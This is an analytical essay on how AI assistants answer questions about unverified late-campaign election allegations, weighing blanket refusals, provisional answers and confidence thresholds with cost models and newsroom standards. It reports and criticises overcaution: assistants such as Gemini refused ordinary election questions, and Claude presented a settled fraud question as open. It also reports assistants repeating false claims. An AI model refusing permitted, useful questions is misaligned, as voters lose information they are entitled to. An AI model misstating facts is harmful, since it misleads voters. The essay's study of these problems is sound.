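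These refusals were responses to questions about which candidate to choose, and that choice depends on a voter's values as well as on facts. An assistant can decline to choose for a voter and still tell her whether a court has convicted one of the candidates.

### The case for refusing

Refusing can stop an assistant from repeating a false claim. Gemini repeated one when asked about the Talarico accusation. Under Google's 2024 restriction, a Texan who asked about it would probably have got a preset message instead, which would have been unhelpful but better than a false claim.

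Broad refusal also made more sense when assistants were less accurate. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that expert testers in early 2024 judged about half of the assistants' answers inaccurate. One answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message, which no state allows.

Assistants have improved at answering questions about how to vote since then. States United found factual errors in 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025, but none in early 2026, when it tested a wider range of questions in fewer states. That weakens the argument for refusing them, although the Dewey Square Group still found errors in several products' answers in October 2026. The argument for refusing remains much stronger for new allegations, which no election office has yet explained on its website.

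Refusing can also protect a developer from accusations of taking sides. Almost any informative answer about a late accusation helps one candidate, and different users may get different answers. Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, reports on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project studying these differences. The researchers said it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, but Adam Berinsky, one of the project's leaders, warned voters not to treat AI as a neutral source. A preset message can be the same for everyone, which also makes it easy to audit.

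Stanusch and colleagues favour strict and consistent blocking of election questions unless developers have other effective safeguards, partly because they worry that people can use chatbots to produce propaganda. But a developer can block a request for a hundred fake posts about a senator and still answer a voter's question about him. Anthropic tests whether a model can make roughly that distinction by giving it a mix of harmful and legitimate prompts.

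### What refusal costs

When an assistant refuses a question, the person may turn to a worse source. Gemini's preset message sent people to Google Search. In NPR and NewsGuard's July 2026 test, the first page of search results left false stories unchallenged more often than chatbots did.

Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the New York Times that people should consider what voters would use instead of AI. He said that a year earlier he would have thought an internet search served them better, but AI tools were becoming more accurate. A refusal that did voters little harm in 2024 may therefore do more harm now. Nobody seems to have tracked where people go after an assistant declines, and some may return to the post that prompted the question.

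A blanket refusal also withholds true revelations. After the courthouse confirmed in 2000 that George W. Bush had been arrested, an assistant following Gemini's 2024 rule would still have declined to discuss it. A voter who asked before and after the confirmation would have received the same reply and not learned that the arrest was real.

Silence also doesn't treat the candidates equally. If the bribe letter is genuine, an assistant that won't discuss it protects the senator from scrutiny. If the letter is forged, the same refusal hurts him, because voters who have seen it don't learn about his denial or any mistakes the forger made. These effects don't balance out in a race with one accusation against one candidate, though a developer could argue that they do over many elections.

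Refusing to discuss candidates at all probably favours famous ones. Voters already knew a good deal about Biden and Trump when Gemini declined to describe them. One Californian told the New York Times that he had turned to Claude because 61 people were running for governor. Without help, a voter like him might fall back on familiar names. Answering may have a similar bias, though. Velez thinks current AI tools favour candidates who appear more often in the local press and on social media.

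Refusal may not even protect the developer's reputation. Fox ran a story on Gemini's refusal to answer questions about the attempt on Trump's life, when people online were already criticising Google over its search results on the shooting. Google had applied the same restriction to questions about Biden, but a user who asked only about Trump couldn't see that.

### Declining the topic, the verdict or the details

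Most of these drawbacks come from refusing to discuss a subject at all. An assistant can refuse much more selectively, as the bribe letter shows.

| What the assistant declines | How it responds to a question about the letter | What the voter misses |
|---|---|---|
| The topic | It says that it can't discuss elections or politicians | Everything, including the senator's denial |
| The verdict | It describes the evidence but doesn't say whether the letter is genuine | Nothing, as long as nobody knows |
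| The details | It discusses the letter but leaves out the senator's brother, whom she hasn't mentioned | Little that would help her judge the letter |

Refusing to discuss a topic is easy to automate, because a filter can block the whole subject without assessing the claim. It is also indiscriminate; in 2024, Gemini declined questions about a shooting, a border and a biography. Discussing a claim but declining to judge whether it is true is harder, because the assistant has to find the evidence and recognise when it is too weak to support a conclusion.

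Withholding a verdict is right only while the evidence is inconclusive. In the Proof News test, Claude called allegations of voter fraud in Georgia in 2020 "a complex political issue". Several official reviews had already upheld Joe Biden's victory there, so the answer presented a settled question as open. An assistant could make the same mistake with a true allegation by still calling it unclear after a court had released records that confirmed it.

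An assistant should leave out only details that wouldn't help the voter judge the letter, so the contract number should stay. If she asks about the brother directly, the assistant has less reason to leave him out.

An assistant asked about the withdrawal video may have to decline to say whether it is a deepfake while confirming that the election office still lists the candidate.

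## Should an assistant's standard change as voting day nears?

An assistant should call a claim true or false only when the evidence is strong enough, and its developer has to decide how much evidence is enough. One position is that the standard should rise as voting day approaches, because voters can't take back their ballots and there may be no time to correct a mistake. The opposing position is that the standard should stay the same all year. On this view, a stricter standard late in the campaign shields candidates who have something to hide, and people will time their claims around it.

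Meta already applies a stricter rule to advertising late in a campaign. Meta (2026) said it would block new ads about politics, elections and social issues in the final week of the US campaign, since "there may not be enough time to contest new claims". Ads that had appeared at least once before that week could keep running. An attack ad that first ran the day before the final week could therefore continue all week, while Meta would block a new ad replying to it. Justice Black found much the same flaw in Alabama's law.

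Election officials have objected to the ban too. Votebeat quotes Gabe Rosenberg, an official in Connecticut, who said the ban would stop his office from sharing facts in the final week that "we didn't know we had to share before the deadline". If a burst pipe really did close two polling places on Monday night, the county couldn't buy an ad to say so, though officials can send voting alerts through Facebook.

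### A cost model

The case for each position depends on how bad a mistake is compared with giving no verdict. The penalties in this table are invented.

| Response | Cost if the claim is true | Cost if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Affirming | 0 | 10 |
| Denying | 10 | 0 |
| Answering provisionally | 2 | 2 |
| Refusing | 3 | 3 |

If the chance that the claim is true is p, the average loss is 10p for denying it and 10(1 − p) for affirming it. A provisional answer has a loss of 2, so denial is better when p is below 20% and affirmation is better when p is above 80%. Between those points, the provisional answer is best. Refusal is never best, because its loss is always 1 more than that of a provisional answer.

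Statisticians call this Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, a 2020 paper on programs that may decline to classify something, gives the same thresholds when declining counts as one-fifth as bad as making a mistake. The program doesn't need an exact probability, since 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. That helps an assistant, which can rarely tell 88% from 96% but may be able to distinguish strong evidence from mixed.

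The thresholds depend only on the ratio between the harm from a mistake and the harm from a provisional answer. If being close to the vote doubled the harm from a mistake to 20 and left the harm from a provisional answer at 2, the thresholds would move to 10% and 90%, as supporters of a stricter standard want. If the harm from a provisional answer also doubled, they would stay at 20% and 80%.

A mistake late in a campaign does more lasting harm than an early one only to the extent that people learn about early mistakes before they vote, and many don't. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (Wack, Duskin and Hodel, 2024) cites research on the 2016 US election which found that fewer than 3% of people exposed to a misleading article also read the fact-check. Some of the others probably learned the truth from ordinary news, so early mistakes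 are still easier to repair, but perhaps not by much.

### When waiting stops helping

A provisional answer is less useful late in the campaign because the user may not come back for an update before she votes. Suppose the loss from a provisional answer therefore rises from 2 to 4, while the loss is still 10 for a mistake and 3 for a refusal. Refusal is now best when the claim has a 30% to 70% chance of being true, denial is best below that range, and affirmation is best above it.

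Anyone who wants more caution will find this result odd. Earlier in the campaign, the assistant would have given a provisional answer to a claim with a 75% chance of being true, but now it should affirm the claim. Under the model, the assistant needs less evidence to give a verdict when withholding one does more harm.

The case for refusal also assumes that its penalty stays at 3, which is hard to justify because a voter who gets a refusal on Monday night has fewer hours to look elsewhere. If lateness adds 2 to the penalty for refusing as well, the total is 5 and refusal is never the best option. The provisional answer is then best between 40% and 60%. Refusal could beat the provisional answer only if its penalty rose by less than 1.

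The case for giving a provisional answer might strengthen a little less as voting day nears than it otherwise would, because such an answer can go out of date. "Nobody had confirmed this by 6 p.m." could mislead someone who rereads it the next morning. A refusal avoids that risk but also leaves out whatever would still have been useful. Nobody seems to have measured either drawback.

The harm probably varies more between claims than between dates. A voter who asks about the polling-place post can call the county clerk, so the harm of a provisional answer that sends her there might be only 0.5. The thresholds would then be 5% and 95%, and an assistant should be that strict about polling places in any week.

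### How long claims take to settle

Suppose the chance that somebody settles a claim within t hours is 1 − exp(−t/12). The 12 is invented, and it implies that people settle half of all claims within about eight hours. The chance of settling a claim before the vote is then 95% with 36 hours left and 39% with six.

Researchers have measured this delay in different ways. In *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, a 2015 study of Twitter, the median true rumour took about two hours to resolve and the median false one more than 14. *A Comprehensive Low and High-level Feature Analysis for Early Rumor Detection* (2017) found that editors at Snopes, an American fact-checking site, took 25.5 hours on average. That average is rough, because the study excluded checks more than 72 hours from the start of an event and included some that Snopes had published before the event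 began.

Users of X, formerly Twitter, write and rate Community Notes, which appear under misleading posts. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that posts received their first helpful note after a median of 15.3 hours. Professional fact-checkers took much longer to check political rumours. Wack and colleagues followed 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated rumours about the 2022 US midterms. Fact-checkers covered only 63 of them, and the median first check appeared four days after the rumour did.

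The table applies the same type of curve to each median, except in the last row, which also counts the rumours that nobody checked.

| What settles the claim | Median time | Chance within 36 hours | Chance within 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 8 hours | 95% | 39% |
| Resolution of a true Twitter rumour | 2 hours | Nearly 100% | 88% |
| Resolution of a false Twitter rumour | 14 hours | 83% | 26% |
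| First helpful Community Note | 15 hours | 80% | 24% |
| First fact-check of a 2022 rumour that received one | 4 days | 23% | 4% |
| First fact-check of any 2022 rumour | Most never received one | 11% | 2% |

The curve predicts that 30% of the 2022 fact-checks would take more than a week, close to the actual 32%. It fits Community Notes badly, because some notes took far longer than others. Their median of 15.3 hours implies an average of about 22 hours under the curve, but the measured average was 65.7 hours. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a finding that X never shows a note on 91% of the posts for which somebody has proposed one.

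A claim can also be settled without a fact-check or a note, as the Macri video was. The bottom rows are therefore too pessimistic for claims that an official or a candidate can answer, but more realistic for the bribe letter.

These delays can go into the cost model. Suppose a provisional answer costs 2 if the voter learns the outcome before she votes and 4 if she doesn't. If we use the invented figure of 12 hours and assume that she hears about any outcome, the average cost is 2.1 with 36 hours left and 3.2 with six. With the figures for all the 2022 rumours, it is already 3.1 three weeks before the vote, 3.8 with 36 hours left and almost 4 with six. For claims that take this long to settle, much of the harm from lack of time occurs well before the final week. There is no single date on which a stricter rule should begin.

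True rumours on Twitter are typically resolved sooner than false ones. Based on the median times, a rumour that starts with an even chance of being true has about a 14% chance if it is still unresolved after six hours, and an assistant using the first cost model would then deny it. That might be reasonable for a reported explosion in a city centre, which reporters can quickly confirm, but not for the bribe letter, which nobody is likely to confirm that quickly even if it is genuine. The medians also leave out rumours that were never resolved.

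Sceptical replies arrive much sooner than verdicts but are weak evidence. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that half of the posts that later got notes received a fact-checking comment within about six minutes. But 79% of posts with no notes or requests for notes also received a fact-checking comment within two hours, so an assistant shouldn't treat one as a sign that a post is false.

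### People who have already voted

A rule that began a week before election day would have started too late for many American voters in 2026. News From The States' *Early voting surges in midterm elections as millions cast their ballots* (2026) reported that more than 34 million people had voted by the afternoon of 27 October. The League of Women Voters cites a preliminary estimate of 124.3 million total ballots, so about 27% of voters had already voted by then.

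A developer could apply a stricter standard once early voting opens, but in some states that period would last a month or more. Someone planning to vote on election day would face the stricter standard while she still had weeks to learn more. A rule based on each person's voting plans would work only for users who mentioned them. A constant standard avoids the problem of choosing when the stricter one should begin.

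### A cut-off that people can plan around

If an assistant stopped giving verdicts on new allegations 48 hours before the polls closed, a forger would have a reason to publish during that period, because the assistant wouldn't call his document fake even if the doctor who supposedly signed it was already dead at the time. A guilty senator would have a reason to stall reporters until the period began. Raising the confidence required for a verdict from 80% to 95% would create weaker versions of the same incentives.

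The scandal model by Gratton and colleagues supports part of this argument. In one version, when voters learn faster whether a scandal is real, accusers with fake scandals release fewer of them and release them later. An assistant that promptly reports the evidence about an allegation helps voters check it. If the assistant stopped doing this for the last two days, voters would have less help when a forger most wants to avoid scrutiny.

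People also evade blunt rules by disguising what they publish. Meta banned political ads in October 2025. SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban* reports that in January 2026, 14 candidates from Hungary's ruling party, Fidesz, placed 181 political ads on Facebook, and Meta removed only 19. The rest avoided party branding and promoted surveys, local events or the candidates themselves. The ban applied all year, so this case doesn't show that rules applied only near a vote are especially easy to evade. Forgers can exploit a constant standard too, by adding whatever details an assistant is likely to check, such as a real contract number.

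### One policy for millions of answers

An assistant applies one policy to everyone who asks, so a mistake in it can reach all of them, whereas a newspaper's mistake reaches its own readers and its rivals may get the story right. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests on X for Grok to check a post. These were a tenth of the requests that matched their search terms in January and February 2026, which implies a total of nearly half a million. Grok's median reply time was 59 seconds.

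An assistant's scale matters because its errors can all go the same way. The number of users alone doesn't change the thresholds, since a million users multiply the harm from every possible response by a million. Suppose 100,000 people in a state ask about a letter that is 85% likely to be genuine. If they consulted separate advisers who each made independent mistakes 15% of the time, about 15,000 people would be misled. If one assistant affirms the letter to all of them, there is an 85% chance that nobody is misled and a 15% chance that all 100,000 are. In a race decided by 30,000 votes, only the assistant's mistake could easily change the winner.

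This is a good reason to demand more than 80% for claims that many people ask about. But it applies in September as well as in the last week, provided people remember the answer. It applies equally to denials, since telling 100,000 people that a genuine letter is forged could also change the winner. Differences between assistants, and between one assistant's answers on different runs, reduce the risk somewhat.

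### Even treatment of claims and parties

A standard can look even-handed and still make true claims harder to establish than false ones. Wack and Warren found that Grok rated 51.4% of posts true, excluding those it rated neither true nor false. These were Grok's own ratings, but in a sample of posts that Perplexity could also rate, Perplexity's ratings matched 84% of Grok's "true" ratings and 80% of its "false" ones. People on X therefore seem to question accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones.

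Fact-checkers seldom confirm accurate claims. Wack and Warren calculated that only 8% of the verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations were "true". Contributors to Community Notes wrote 2,981 notes saying posts in the sample were accurate, but X displayed none of them because its rules don't allow it. If an assistant required a fact-checker's verdict before taking a position on a late claim, it would deny many false claims and confirm hardly any true ones. It should also accept court records and independent reporting, like those that confirmed George W. Bush's arrest.

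Rumours are also unevenly divided between the parties. Of the 135 midterm rumours that Wack and colleagues studied, mainly right-leaning users promoted 113 and mainly left-leaning users promoted 19. Fact-checkers covered 52% of the right-leaning rumours and 21% of the left-leaning ones. Much of the gap reflected the rumours' topics. Fact-checkers covered all nine rumours about statistically improbable results, but only six of the 32 about people being prevented from voting. An assistant that relied only on finished fact-checks would reproduce that imbalance, even if nobody designed it to favour a party.

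Equal treatment can't mean equal numbers of verdicts for each party. Suppose 40 late allegations target one party and 12 target the other, and a quarter of each group are true. A rule against late verdicts would stop an assistant from confirming ten true allegations against the first party and three against the second, and from denying 30 false ones against the first and nine against the second. Which party gained would depend on how many voters believed each allegation.

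A standard that changes on a particular date adds another kind of unfairness. Suppose the bar for affirming a claim rises from 80% to 90% on a Tuesday. A letter accusing a Democrat appears on Monday and one accusing a Republican appears on Wednesday, each 85% likely to be genuine. An assistant would affirm the first but not the second. The Democrat and the Republican's opponents would both have good reason to complain.

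### Whether a model can follow a moving threshold

Developers can tell a model how sure it must be before it answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes test instructions that set a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 80%, a mistake loses 4 points. The first cost model has the same 4-to-1 ratio, because a wrong verdict raises the cost by 8 compared with a provisional answer, while a correct one lowers it by 2.

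Models follow instructed confidence thresholds only approximately. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 27B. Without an instructed threshold, the model was more likely to decline than to answer only when its confidence was below about 39%. It declined more often as the instructed threshold rose, but it gave its own confidence only about two-thirds of the weight it should have, which made it somewhat too cautious.

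Newer models may do better, but judging an hour-old allegation is harder than estimating whether an answer to a test question is right. If a developer raised the threshold from 80% to 90% for the last week, it couldn't be sure how much the assistant's answers would change. It could simulate the change beforehand, but it would have far less real-world experience with the new threshold than with one it had used for months.

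## What should a provisional answer contain?

When the evidence is too weak for a verdict, an assistant still has to tell the voter something. Suppose she asks at 6 p.m. on Monday whether the invented bribe letter is real. The table shows a provisional answer, a hedged answer and a refusal.

| Response | Text |
|---|---|
| Provisional | "I can't tell you whether this letter is genuine. As of 6 p.m. on Monday, I found no reporter, court or prosecutor who has authenticated it or traced a payment. An anonymous account posted it on Saturday without explaining where it came from. The senator calls it a forgery. State records show that the company did win the road contract, but a forger could have looked that up. Bank records or a witness from the company could settle the matter, though probably not before the polls close tomorrow. The Courier, a local newspaper, says it is looking into the letter,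 so check its site before you vote." |
| Hedged | "There are unconfirmed reports that the senator may have accepted money from a construction company. He disputes the allegations, which have caused considerable controversy. Consider consulting several reliable sources before you vote." |
| Refusing | "I'm not able to discuss candidates or elections. A search engine may be able to help." |

The hedged answer makes the evidence sound stronger than it is, because "reports" suggests that several people have investigated when the only source is one anonymous post.

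Most of what a provisional answer should contain follows from the rules that news organisations and regulators have written for reporters who must publish before they know everything. An assistant can't apply all of these rules, because it can't phone anyone and it answers each person separately.

### The time of the check and the established facts

The answer gives the day and time because it may soon be out of date. When Full Fact put the same questions to chatbots before and after publishing its fact-checks, some of the answers changed. Two neighbours who ask about the letter a day apart could therefore get contradictory answers, and would need the times to tell which was newer. The day is as important as the hour because people may come across a screenshot of the answer later in the week.

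When the Associated Press (2006) corrects an old story, it asks the newspapers and broadcasters that used the story to run the correction too. An assistant normally can't reach the people it has already answered, so it has to warn them in the original answer.

The road contract is in the state's records, so the assistant can state it without "reportedly" or "allegedly". But it should also say how little the contract proves, because "The company did win the contract" on its own sounds like confirmation of the bribe. *Section Seven* (2017), the fairness rules of the British broadcasting regulator Ofcom, requires programme makers to take reasonable care not to present or omit material facts in a way that is unfair to someone. A true fact stated without its context can be unfair in this way.

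The assistant should leave out background that doesn't bear on the claim, partly because that background may be wrong. Full Fact asked AI models whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. One Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports, but falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs. The links it gave as evidence led to fake news articles.

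### The source and the reply

Reuters' handbook, *Standards & Values*, forbids reporters to cite "sources" when they have only one. Reuters will publish a story from a single anonymous source only in exceptional cases, with special authorisation, when it trusts the source and the source has direct knowledge. The Associated Press requires reporters who rely on a document to describe how they obtained it, as far as they can, and to give the source's motive where it is relevant. In a later explanation of its standards, the Associated Press bans quoting social media posts when nobody knows who is behind the account.

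Neither agency would be likely to run a story based on the letter alone. An assistant has a reason to discuss it anyway, since the voter has already seen it and wants to know how far to trust it. Reuters normally reports facts, not rumours, but it makes a similar exception for rumours that move financial markets. It accepts a duty to explain why a market is moving and to try to confirm or refute the rumour.

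The newsroom rule that best fits an assistant is the Associated Press's rule on repeating another outlet's story based on anonymous sources. AP reporters must first try to get the information on the record or confirm it themselves. If they use the story, they must credit the outlet and pass on its description of its sources. An assistant gets nearly everything it knows about a new claim from other people's pages and can't interview anyone to confirm it, but it can still credit the outlet and pass on how the outlet describes its sources. For example, "The Courier reports that two former employees recognised the letterhead" is much more useful to a voter than "according to media reports".

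Reporters also have to give the accused person a chance to answer. Ofcom's rules call for an "appropriate and timely opportunity to respond" to an allegation of wrongdoing. The Associated Press allows a reasonable time, which may be shorter when a story is urgent, and requires reporters who can't reach someone to explain how they tried.

An assistant can only look for a reply that someone has already published. If it finds none, it should write "I found no reply from the senator" rather than "The senator did not respond", which would imply that somebody had asked him. If he has declined to comment and given a reason, such as an ongoing investigation, the assistant should include the reason, as Ofcom expects broadcasters to do where leaving it out would be unfair.

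The verb used to report a denial also matters. Reuters advises against "refute", which means to disprove, and against "insists", which can suggest that the reporter has taken a side. "The senator calls it a forgery" neither endorses nor belittles his reply. The assistant doesn't need to give his denial as much space as the evidence, particularly when he would have denied the claim whether or not it was true.

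### What is missing, and where to look next

Reuters tells its reporters to "be explicit about what you don't know." For the letter, that means naming the missing evidence, which is a trace of the payment and an authentication of the document. An assistant should also make clear that it is describing search results by saying "I found no evidence" rather than "There is no evidence." It has no basis for the broader claim if it can't open the one newspaper with a story on the letter. Even "I found no evidence" means little if the search was poor.

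Reuters tells reporters to try to disprove a story as well as prove it. An assistant should look for mistakes like those that exposed the forged medical report in São Paulo, such as a signature by someone who had died. If it checks the date, the company's address and the signatory's job and finds no mismatch, it can say so but should add that this proves little.

The last part of the answer tells the voter what could settle the claim and whether that is likely to happen before the vote. If only bank records could prove an alleged bribe, an answer usually won't come in time, and a voter who knows this can stop waiting and decide on other grounds. Telling that voter to "check back later" would wrongly suggest that an answer is coming. Full Fact advises people to look beyond chatbots for credible primary sources. The assistant can make this easier by naming a particular newspaper or records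 office instead of referring to "several reliable sources".

Some newsroom rules work badly for AI assistants. Reuters holds that "it's better to be late than wrong", and a news agency can delay a story while it checks, but a voter can't use an answer that arrives after she has voted. An assistant can give her a provisional answer in time, and that answer can be accurate even though nobody has finished checking the claim. An assistant also shouldn't copy the polling-day silence that Ofcom's *Section six* (2024) imposes on British broadcasters, since the people asking have already seen the claim.

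Usually only one person reads an assistant's answer, so a missing denial can easily go unnoticed. A fixed set of parts helps because developers can check a large sample of answers for a time, a source and a reply much more easily than they can judge whether each answer was "balanced".

### Firm answers for the other two cases

The withdrawal video and the polling-place post need fewer parts, because an official record answers the question that matters most to the voter. Suppose she asks at 9:40 p.m. on Sunday why the candidate for governor has quit. The assistant could reply:

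> "She has not formally withdrawn, and her name is still on the ballot. I checked the state election office's candidate list at 9:40 p.m. on Sunday. People are sharing a video in which she appears to say she is leaving the race. I can't tell from the clip whether it is genuine, and I haven't found a statement about it from her campaign. The campaign's website is the best place to look for one."

The first sentence corrects the premise of the question and gives the voter the fact she most needs. The Tribunal Electoral in Buenos Aires did something similar in 2025, when PRO's alliance asked for a public clarification that no list had withdrawn. The tribunal stated in its order that Silvia Lospennato's candidacy and her alliance's list were still in force.

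When an unverified video about a candidate's withdrawal is circulating, the answer should state firmly whether she is on the ballot and give only a provisional judgment of the video. Her name on the ballot doesn't prove that she is still campaigning, because by the last weekend it may be too late to remove it, as it was for Jim Gavin in Ireland. If she posts a denial on her verified account at 10 p.m., as Macri did, the assistant can call the video false from then on.

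The assistant should link to the full list of candidates. Ofcom requires British broadcasters to name every candidate when they report on a constituency, though a radio station that repeats a report during the day can direct listeners to a website that lists them all. A link serves the same purpose without adding a dozen names to a short answer.

For the polling-place post, suppose the county has noticed the rumour. At 10:20 p.m. on Monday the assistant could reply:

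> "No polling places have moved. The county election office said in a notice posted at 9:50 tonight that the message about a burst pipe is false. Polls are open from 7 a.m. to 8 p.m. tomorrow. The office's lookup tool, linked here, shows where you vote. If you hear anything different in the morning, the county clerk can tell you by phone whether it's true before you set out."

The answer can be firm because the office posted its notice after the rumour began and addressed it directly. If the assistant had found only the lookup tool, it should have given the clerk's number first, then said that the tool still showed the usual polling places but might not include a change made in the past hour. If the pipe had burst, the answer should have opened with the new address.

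The answer doesn't mention the school across town, because a voter in a hurry might remember the name and forget that it was wrong. It also doesn't discuss who started the message, because that doesn't affect where she should go. The link to the lookup tool means she doesn't have to type her home address into the chat.

### Should the answer include a probability?

"There is a 40% chance that the letter is genuine" is clearer than "it is possible that the letter is genuine", which one reader may take to mean 10% and another 60%. With enough past cases, a developer could also test whether about 40% of the letters rated at 40% were genuine, which can't be done if the answers only said "possible".

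AI systems have become good at forecasting, a related task. They took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, in September 2026, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). A month earlier, de Neufville (2026), who has been working with an AI forecasting company, judged AI forecasters close to top human performance in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. In 2025 he had thought that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion about its own benchmark in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events.

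These results come from the best systems, and the ordinary assistant a voter uses may not be nearly as good. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points.

Forecasting contests also use questions that somebody can settle by a known date, such as how many cars a company will deliver in a quarter. The forecaster has past figures to start from and soon finds out whether it was right. But people may never find out whether the senator took the money, and there are no figures on what share of anonymous scanned letters are genuine. The carmaker also isn't trying to fool the forecaster, whereas a forger designs a letter to look real.

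A record of settled allegations would also be an imperfect test of an assistant's estimates. Suppose an assistant gave each of 100 letters a 40% chance of being genuine, and people later determined whether 30 of them were. If forgeries are easier to expose than genuine letters are to authenticate, forgeries will be overrepresented among those 30, and the assistant will look too trusting even if its estimates were right.

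Readers may also attach a number to the wrong claim. Suppose the letter is 70% likely to be genuine. Suppose too that a genuine letter would mean an 80% chance that the senator took a bribe, since an employee might have invented the payment to hide a theft, and that there is a 10% chance he took one even if the letter is forged. The chance that he took a bribe is then:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, or 59%

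An opponent could still post a screenshot with the caption "AI says 70% chance he took the bribe". People would see a number that was wrong for the claim and none of the reasons behind it.

An assistant therefore shouldn't volunteer a percentage for a claim like the bribe letter until its developer has tested its estimates on past allegations. It can say which way the evidence points and how strongly, as in "the contract is real, which supports the letter only slightly". If the voter asks for a number, pretending to have no view would be evasive. The assistant can explain that any estimate would depend mostly on a guess about what share of such letters are genuine. In the earlier invented figures for late claims, changing that kind of guess moved the answer from 25% to 57%.

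### Follow-up questions and pressure for a verdict

Many people will reply to a provisional answer with "So did he do it or not?" The assistant can shorten its answer, but it shouldn't change it, because the voter's impatience isn't evidence about the senator. "I don't know, and I haven't found anyone who does" is a complete reply. Her saying that everyone knows he is corrupt, or that the letter is obviously a Russian fake, isn't evidence either. If she supplies new information, such as a link to a court filing, the assistant should read it and be ready to change its answer completely.

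A provisional answer can also help her decide how to vote without settling the claim. Unlike a newspaper, an assistant can ask her whether the letter would change her vote if it were genuine. If she would vote for the senator regardless because of his position on schools, or against him regardless, she doesn't need to know whether it is. If it would change her vote, the assistant can ask when she plans to vote, since voting at 7 p.m. on Tuesday instead of 7 a.m. would give her 12 more hours to check for news.

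If a voter asks "Has he been accused of anything before?", the answer should include how any earlier accusations were resolved. Reuters' rules say reporters must not present allegations as fact or charges as a sign of guilt. If prosecutors charged the senator in 2019 and a jury acquitted him, an answer that mentions only the charge would mislead the voter. If he was convicted, the answer should say so and add that the conviction doesn't show the letter is authentic.

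If the voter returns to the same conversation at noon on Tuesday, the assistant should search again instead of relying on Monday's results, and begin its reply with whatever has changed. If its earlier answer contained a mistake, the assistant should call it a mistake. The Associated Press requires its staff to label corrections of factual errors as corrections, and bans euphemisms such as "clarifies" and "changes".

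### Requests to write a post about the claim

Some people will ask the assistant to write a post saying that the senator took a bribe. The post would reach people who had never heard of the letter, so the assistant couldn't rely on the usual defence that it is discussing a rumour with someone who raised it.

OpenAI bans using its products to create or distribute "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate. It also bans election interference, attempts to discourage voting, and deception about where AI-made content came from. It does let campaigns use its tools for everyday writing. A request for 200 versions of a post attacking the senator would probably break the rule on scaled messaging. A request from one voter for help with a post to her friends is much harder to judge, because she could have written it herself and has every right to criticise a politician.

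The assistant can help her express an opinion without presenting the allegation as fact. It should decline to write "Senator took a bribe for road contract", and could offer this:

> "An anonymous account has posted a letter that appears to show a payment to our senator. He says it's forged, and I haven't seen anyone authenticate it. I'd like him to publish his dealings with the company before we vote."

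The post still spreads the accusation, and some developers may reasonably prefer not to help with it at all. "Did our senator take a bribe?" would be a worse compromise, since a question can damage someone's reputation almost as much as a statement can. The assistant should treat the senator's supporters the same way, declining to call the letter a proven forgery if one of them asks for a post that does.

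The false polling-place post could stop people from voting even if it expressed doubt, so the assistant should decline to write even a hedged version and offer to draft a message that links to the county's notice. If the closure is real, helping someone spread the official notice quickly is one of the more useful things the assistant can do that night.

### Swapping the parties

Developers could adapt Anthropic's test of political even-handedness to allegations by changing only the accused senator's party, though swapping the parties fairly takes some care.

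The senator should be fictional, because a model may know things about a real one that justify a different answer. Both versions should also come with the same search results, apart from the party labels. A live search would return different pages for each party, so the test would partly measure differences in the search results. The senator should have the same job and influence in both versions, because changing even a fictional senator's party can change the evidence. For example, if one party controls the state government, its senators may find it easier to steer a road contract.

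Testers would then compare the order and wording of the answers as well as the verdicts. An assistant could decline to judge both letters and still favour one party by mentioning the denial first for a Democrat and last for a Republican, or by writing that one "says" and the other "claims". Testers should also swap the asker's stated politics. A voter who says she is a Republican should get the same account of the letter as one who says she is a Democrat.

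Small samples won't reveal much about whether the assistant treats the parties equally. Suppose it affirms the letter in 12 of 100 answers about the Democrat and 20 of 100 about the Republican. Even if it treated both parties equally, a gap at least that large would turn up about 12% of the time. The same percentages in 1,000 answers for each party would almost never arise by chance. Those answers should cover dozens of allegations, because answers about one letter would show only how the assistant treats that letter.

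An assistant that called every letter a forgery would pass the swap, so the test must include some letters that the supplied records clearly authenticate and some that they clearly discredit. Testers can then check whether the assistant is accurate as well as even-handed. When the records don't settle whether a letter is authentic, both versions should get a provisional answer with the same parts.
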